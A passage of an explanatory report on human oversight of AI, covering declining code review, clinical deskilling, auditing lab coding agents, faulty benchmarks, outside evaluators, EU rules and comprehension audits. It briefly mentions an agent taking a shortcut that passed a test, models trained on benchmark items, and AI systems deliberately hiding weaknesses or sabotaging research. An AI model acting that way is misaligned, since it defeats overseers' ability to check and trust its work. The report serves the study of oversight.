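The company also had more developers by then, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which doubled each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered about 84% by the end, up from 19%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without commenting.

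These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages apply to those totals, the number with a reviewer's comment rose from 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99.

A shortage of time probably explains much of the decline. Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI's work more than people's, since pull requests the company labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same developer in the same month. But part of the decline resulted from a management decision, because late in the study the company began automatically approving some changes with only an AI review.

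He and colleagues could estimate AI's effect on output by comparing developers who had started using it with colleagues who had not. But they could track review coverage only for the company as a whole. Without comparing it to a similar company that had set no target, nobody can tell how much coverage would have fallen anyway.

### Why steady revert rates prove little

The company's usual signs of quality hardly changed. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, down from 91% earlier, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not conclude that review was as good as before.

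A high merge rate is no evidence of good review, because reviewers who approve everything also produce one. Reverts are more informative, but someone has to notice a fault before undoing it. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty. If reviewers stop half of these and developers later notice and revert half of the rest, 0.5% of all changes are reverted and another 0.5% stay in the product as undiscovered faults. Now suppose reviewers stop none, and developers, who know the code less well, notice and revert only a quarter. The revert rate is still 0.5%, but undiscovered faults have tripled to 1.5% of all changes.

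Developers may also repair a fault instead of undoing the change that caused it. He and colleagues estimate that with AI, each developer submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. But the researchers did not know which files each change affected, and this check leaves out repairs by other developers. A weakness that an AI system had deliberately hidden might cause no fixes or reverts until somebody exploited it.

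To check whether review had held up, the company could ask experienced engineers to re-examine a random sample of changes merged before and after the target. It could also plant faults to see whether reviewers catch them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) discusses a similar proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which an AI company tests whether its everyday oversight would catch an AI system told to sabotage its research.

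### Review in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of public code at 224 organizations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the others. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, the same share as before. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, so comments per line could have fallen even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before.

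Two other counts of how closely people examine AI's work could both be true, although they seem to disagree. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged pull requests people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it covers received more comments on average than those from people. A few pull requests with many comments can raise the average even if most have none. For example, if one in ten gets 20 comments and the other nine get none, the average is two. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern among accounts that submit changes in bulk, where only 3–7% of pull requests had any human comments on the code.

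Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work experts cannot understand. The evidence from software fits this, since the reviewers were handling ordinary features and bug fixes. But more time may not be enough. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by models, and that he barely looks at raw code any more.

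### Whether overseers lose their skill

An overseer who relies on AI every day may lose the skill needed to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI detection tool. They compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

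Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the study provided the first real-world data that might indicate that using AI in colonoscopy reduces skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the season may have affected the results.

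A comparison group would help separate these explanations. If the rate at similar centres without AI had fallen from 28% to 25% over the same months, only about three of the six percentage points could be due to AI. Budzyń's team told The Hospitalist that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, all of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One or two careless doctors are therefore unlikely to have caused it, but a change that affected all the centres could have.

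A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using an AI polyp detector. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last figures did not differ significantly. The experienced doctors' rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

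The two studies are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when a detector was on, a habit that might carry over to examinations without it.

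The Norwegian result also does not rule out a loss of skill. Its margin of error allows for a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and this study had no comparison group either. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six people.

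There is firmer evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), whom Bodkin and colleagues cite, ran randomized experiments with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and they were not significantly faster on average.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that better AI can weaken oversight, because people stay competent through practice and a more capable system takes over more of that practice. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. The article recommends regular work without AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot.

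It proposes testing whether overseers could still do the job without the AI, which is stricter than verification requires. Biologists can check AlphaFold's prediction of a protein's shape by measuring the shape, even though they could not have predicted it themselves. The test suits work like colonoscopy better, because doctors find what the AI missed by looking for it themselves.

### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

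People who delegate work to AI agents have to check how the agents did it as well as what they produced. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes how a team in a computational biology laboratory tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. The team runs the agents on prepared tasks and then studies their results and records, rather than watching them continuously. Passi and Singh use these cases to discuss three forms of oversight.

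Post-hoc auditing means reviewing an agent's work after it has finished. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the test. The team discovered the shortcut only by examining how the agent had reached its answer.

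This kind of audit can take more time than the task is worth. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A summary written by an agent would be shorter, but it might be wrong.

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent while it works, when a person can still stop it. One of the biologists, whom the report calls Ryo, uses a simple graph to check an analysis of how flies walk. A fly's left and right legs should move alternately, so if the two lines on the graph don't alternate, something has gone wrong. But the graph can look normal even when the analysis is wrong. For example, the programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another language, numbers them from one. An agent that passes data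 between them without adjusting for this will attach every label to the wrong video frame. A person monitoring the agent would have to notice such an error before the agent built further steps on it.

Steering means giving an agent instructions and limits before it starts. The laboratory team disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. An agent given few details may choose a bad method. If the scientists give many details, they do much of the work themselves, and in a test they may give away the solution. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but cost more to run. Steering also depends on someone foreseeing what could go wrong, and few people would think to tell an agent not to let one fly represent the rest.

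In these cases, experts with enough time and access to the records found the errors, which suggests that circumstances and tools limit oversight here, rather than the human mind. But finding such errors was the team's job, and the fieldwork does not show how often a scientist with a paper to finish would find them, or how many the team missed. Passi and Singh warn that employers may make users responsible for an agent's failures without giving them the time, authority and information to prevent those failures.

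### Faulty benchmarks

The margin in the fruit-fly test was wide enough that a wrong method could pass. Other tests, including some that people use to judge the most capable AI systems, mark correct work as wrong.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real projects, with automatic tests that check whether a solution works. It is called "Verified" because software developers screened the problems before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole set), had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

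The World Economic Forum article says that leading systems now solve well over 90% of SWE-bench Verified, and uses this as evidence that AI has overtaken the people who supervise it. But if the faulty tests rejected every correct solution, a system that solved all 500 problems correctly would score only about 84%. A higher score means either that the faulty tests accept some correct solutions or that the systems had learned what the tests required. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so the second explanation is at least partly right. High scores are therefore weaker evidence of programming ability than they seem.

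The auditors used the models' failures to decide where to look. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject good work, but it would miss tests that accept bad work, because models pass those. To find the second kind, people would have to examine solutions that had passed, as the biologists did with the fruit flies.

Mathematical benchmarks have had similar trouble. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organization behind it, published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest level now has 43 problems, down from 50. If an answer key is wrong, a system loses a point for giving the right answer, and people who trust the score will underestimate what the system can do.

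The errors in FrontierMath were a fixable problem with the test, and Epoch corrected them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified rather than repairing it, and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Developers and researchers had relied on SWE-bench Verified for about 18 months before OpenAI published its audit, and anyone who based a decision on its scores during that time was using a faulty test.

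### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have often had to judge a model by its answers, without seeing how the company developed it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Bodkin and colleagues describe the promised access as similar to an employee's. Anthropic also called on governments to require such access.

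Placing evaluators inside AI companies could be a large change. Bodkin and colleagues contrast it with AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators that covers access to AI systems, data and documents but does not require access to the underlying code, the development process or the staff. An evaluator inside the company could ask an engineer why a test was dropped, or compare a published result with the original records.

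Later in September, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce it in court. An evaluator who depends on a company for income or continued access also has a reason to keep quiet about bad results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that there are few leading AI companies, so an evaluator who loses one as a client cannot easily replace it. They would prefer compulsory audits in which the company does not choose the auditor. Even then, an auditor who cannot delay a release has to rely on someone else to act on any danger the audit finds.

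### The EU's oversight rules

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

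These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work. The duties would not cover most AI-written software, so they would not generally apply to reviewers like those at the company He and colleagues studied.

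The two articles treat poor oversight mainly as a result of circumstances that better design, training and authority can fix. They set no limit on how many outputs one person may review in a day. A company could train its reviewers well, give them full authority to reject outputs and still allow them only thirty seconds for each one. The requirement to provide support might cover review time, but regulators or courts would have to decide.

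In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them. He thinks the policies do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and by letting officials blame the person meant to be in charge. He proposes that before using an algorithm, a public body should have to justify its use and present evidence that the planned oversight works.

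Green wrote before the experiments on overseeing language models, some of which are more encouraging than the evidence he had. For example, the AI fact-checker described earlier helped people who saw its evidence but not its verdict. But researchers needed an experiment to discover this. That supports his proposal, because a rule that only requires competent people would also permit showing them the verdict.

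The four conditions for effective oversight described earlier, which include causal power and epistemic access, help identify what is missing in a particular case (Sterz et al., 2024). The reviewers at the software company could presumably reject a change, so they had causal power, but many approved changes without enough time to understand them. An outside evaluator may have the opposite problem, fully understanding a danger but having no power to delay the release, and training would not help much in either case.

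### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that rules on oversight don't specify how much an overseer must understand. They call the minimum level of understanding the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. An overseer above it can check an AI system's work, reconstruct what went wrong after an unusual event, and recognize when the system is outside the conditions it can handle. They do not expect overseers to be able to do the whole job. A programmer, for example, may forget a language's exact syntax but must still know what the program is for, what must always be true of it and how it could fail. Their threshold is a more reasonable demand than the World Economic Forum article's test.

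They also claim that oversight often collapses suddenly once overseers' understanding falls below the threshold. In normal conditions, the AI makes up for what overseers no longer know, so nobody notices the loss until an unusual failure occurs that the overseers cannot deal with.

However, a sudden failure can follow a gradual loss. Suppose a team could once have handled 90% of unusual failures, and the figure drops by ten percentage points a year. If such failures happen only once every few years, the first one the team cannot handle will come as a shock, even though its understanding never suddenly collapsed. The evidence from real workplaces does not show a threshold either. Review coverage at the software company declined over many months, and the Polish doctors still found most of the adenomas they would have found before. Setting a minimum, as countries do for drivers' eyesight, may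 still be useful, but someone would have to choose the level.

Lin and colleagues suggest regular checks of what people understand without AI's help. Bodkin and colleagues have designed a procedure for AI companies called a comprehension audit. An independent auditor chooses a piece of research or software and questions the people responsible for it, as in an oral examination. Those people may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. If nobody can explain an important part, the company must pause any release that depends on it until someone can.

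The auditors could examine a random sample of projects. If the people responsible would fail on a quarter of all projects, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75¹⁷ is less than 0.01. If they would fail on only 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. The procedure is therefore better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than at finding one dangerous project.

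The audits would also require contributors to explain only how they trained a model, not why it behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully explain that. A team could pass without knowing whether its model would plant a weakness in a customer's software.

Barrett and colleagues propose a similar requirement for people who decide whether to release or use an AI system. Each would have to show that they can explain the safety case, reason from it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it and revise it. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on decision-makers. Bodkin and colleagues have not tried their audits at an AI company either.

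Such audits might improve oversight even before anyone fails one. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But a programmer could explain a program well and still overlook a fault in it. A company could test whether the audits help by introducing them for randomly chosen teams, planting similar faults in every team's work, and comparing how many the audited and unaudited teams catch.
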